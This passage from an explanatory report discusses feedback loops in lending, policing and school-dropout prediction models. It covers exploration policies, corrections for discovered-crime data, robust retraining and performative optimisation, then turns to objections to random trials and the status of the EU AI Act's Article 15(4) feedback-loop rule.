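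Wei argues that general bandit rules earn less than a policy designed for selective labels. A later version of Wei's method handles applicants with different characteristics by combining a model's predicted success rate with a measure of its uncertainty. Wei compared it with an upper-confidence rule on lending and criminal-justice data. Upper-confidence rules also make no random choices, so their records contain no approval probabilities between 0 and 1. Without those, the organisation can't reweight the records to evaluate other policies. A lender that wants to use an upper-confidence rule and still evaluate other policies could add a small random element.

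### Correcting records of discovered crime

When a police department patrols two areas, the number of crimes it discovers in each depends partly on how often officers go there. If officers spend 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A even when the two areas have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

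In the urn model, the department draws a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime, and adds a new ball only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If *x* is A's share of the balls and a and b are the crime rates, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

- for A: *x* × a × (1 − *x*)
- for B: (1 − *x*) × b × *x*

Both expressions share the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the urn contains. With rates of 10% and 11%, A supplies 47.6% of new balls, which is its true share of crime. A's share of the urn therefore moves towards 47.6% instead of towards zero.

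Reports from residents don't need this filter, because they don't depend on where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues count that day's reports from the area without an officer at full weight, since no officer was there to discover crimes.

The department can filter the data before they reach the prediction software, so it doesn't need access to the software. In the simulations with Oakland data, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the right shares. After the correction, PredPol's allocations still fluctuated noisily, but around the right share.

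Much of that noise comes from discarding data. With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split of patrols, the filter discards 82% of discovered crimes. The department could instead keep them all and weight each by the inverse of the area's chance of a visit, so that a crime found in B counts as ten and one found in A as 1.1. However, a single discovery in B then has a large effect.

The correction also depends on random patrols. A department that always visits the area with more recorded crime never collects records from the other, and discarding some of the records it has doesn't change that. The correction assumes that officers and residents detect crime equally well everywhere. It suits a department that wants to patrol in proportion to crime, but one that wants to discover as many crimes as possible would do worse with it.

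### Retraining with worst-case bounds

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to retrain a lending model without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender uses actual outcomes for the people it accepted. For each refused person, it estimates a range of plausible repayment rates, then fits a model that performs well even if the true rates are at the unfavourable end of their ranges.

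The lender calculates the ranges from similar people it has accepted at any time. To do this, it must assume how quickly the chance of repayment can change between applicants. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score. If 80% of accepted applicants at some score repay, then between 50% and 100% of applicants two units away would. Each accepted applicant gives such a range, and the lender keeps the part that all the ranges share.

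Robust retraining greatly reduces the model's error in the paper's extreme example, where everyone would repay but ordinary retraining leads the lender to refuse 90% of applicants and estimate their chance of repaying at 0.7%. With robust retraining and the widest possible range for the refused group, from 0 to 100%, the estimate is 47%. The right model gives 50%, which is also the lender's threshold for accepting applicants, so the lender still refuses them all, and further retraining doesn't get it out of the trap. If the lender could establish just that at least one in nine of them would repay, robust retraining would return the right model and the lender would accept everyone.

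Valdrighi and colleagues prove more generally that if retraining with everyone's outcomes would converge, robust retraining ends up within a bounded distance of the same stable point. The bound is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people and the ranges are narrower. They don't prove that robust retraining itself converges, and the stable point may be far from the performative optimum.

The method was tested on simulated lending based on American credit scores. Each of 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants, whose scores then changed in response to the model, and the lender was penalized for scoring Black and white applicants differently. The ranges for refused applicants soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points. Of the methods tested, robust retraining came closest to a lender that could see every outcome, and it nearly matched that lender's prediction error. Training only on accepted applicants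 ended further away, and reusing data from earlier rounds didn't help.

These results provide little evidence about escaping a trap, because by the end the refused applicants had a repayment chance of roughly 16–24%, far below the 50% threshold, and the lender was right to refuse most of them. In the main runs, the researchers also gave the lender the correct limit on how quickly repayment can change, although using limits up to 50% too high or too low barely affected prediction error. In practice, a lender that uses a threshold can't learn this limit from accepted applicants. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small number of random approvals. The method therefore still needs some exploration, but it reduces the amount required.

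### Aiming for the performative optimum

To find the best prediction when predictions change outcomes, an organisation has to learn how people respond to predictions it doesn't currently make. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure by Lin and Zrnic with three steps:

1. Deploy a variety of models and record the data that each produces.
2. Fit a model of how the data depend on the deployed model.
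3. Use it to choose the model with the lowest predicted performative risk.

The predictions have to vary because a single model gives the same prediction to all students with the same characteristics, so its records can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. A district could assign different predictions to similar schools in the same year. A recession would then affect all the schools alike and wouldn't be mistaken for feedback.

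The result depends on assuming the right form for the response. For example, if the school where dropout jumps from 20% to 70% tries predictions of 20% and 70% and fits a straight line, it will conclude that the dropout rate always equals the prediction. It would then expect a prediction of 0% or 100% to be perfectly accurate. In fact, 20% of students would drop out after a prediction of 0% and 70% after a prediction of 100%. The squared errors would be 0.20 and 0.30, both worse than the 0.16 from predicting 20%. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a more cautious method by Xue and Sun, which guards against the worst case among responses close to the estimated one.

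The biggest drawback of these methods is probably the time they take. Borrowers may take years to change their finances, and a school waits years to learn who graduates. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that few studies have tried the methods outside simulations, partly for this reason.

To stay at the optimum, the school with a feedback strength of 0.5 can't go back to ordinary retraining. It would have to keep using its model of teachers' responses in training, or stop showing teachers the predictions.

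### Objections to exploration

Exploration uses some people to gather information that mainly benefits others. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. But refusal harms people too, as the South African experiment found, so the effect on the people in the trial depends on whom the lender picks. If repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, as assumed earlier, a loan raises scores on average when the chance of repayment is above 67%. Trial loans to group B would pass this test even if the lender's 70% estimate were right. The random approvals in Spain, 66% of which ended in default, would have lowered scores by 49 points on average. Such losses are a good reason to limit trials to applicants near the threshold or groups with little data. A lender could also write off defaulted trial loans without reporting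 them.

Random choices can be dangerous in medicine and bail decisions. Few people would accept a court that released defendants by lottery when it expected them to commit violent crimes, or a hospital that withheld a treatment known to work. Trial loans to a single ethnic group might also break anti-discrimination law. There are safer ways to get information. A court can compare lenient and strict judges who receive cases at random, which requires no extra releases. A hospital can give a diagnostic test to a random sample of patients whom its model classifies as healthy, without changing their treatment. Where doctors really don't know which treatment is better, as with the patients whose model-driven care had ended all evidence about radiotherapy, they would normally run a clinical trial with consent. If every decision-maker would refuse certain people and nobody can safely accept them,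 the outcome of accepting them will remain unknown.

Another objection to exploration is that it can't undo a difference that has become real. In Coate and Loury's model, randomly trying applicants from the group that trains less would only strengthen the case for the existing policy. The remedies in that model are a lasting, publicly announced change of standard or a subsidy for workers. Both take longer than a trial of individual applicants and usually cost more.

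### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape the data the system later uses, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include credit assessment, hiring, education and law enforcement.

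Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the rule as applying to systems that learn online, meaning they keep updating as data arrive. A model that is trained once and never updated can also cause a feedback loop, and they suggest that Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, may cover it. A model that a lender refits once a year falls between these cases, and the wording doesn't make clear which rule applies.

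The rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. Systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and the amended *Article 113*. The article also gives AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, confirms both dates.

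The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows the Commission to limit the requirement for AI in certain regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well. A new Article 4a also lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its rules for organisations that use high-risk systems specifically mention cases where outputs influence later inputs, but don't require these organisations to look for bias.

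Access to such data would help a lender notice that it approves nobody from group B, but it wouldn't show how many people in that group would have repaid. Neither Article 15(4) nor Article 4a requires random approvals or any other way of collecting the missing outcomes. Technical standards could eventually specify which measures are enough. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.
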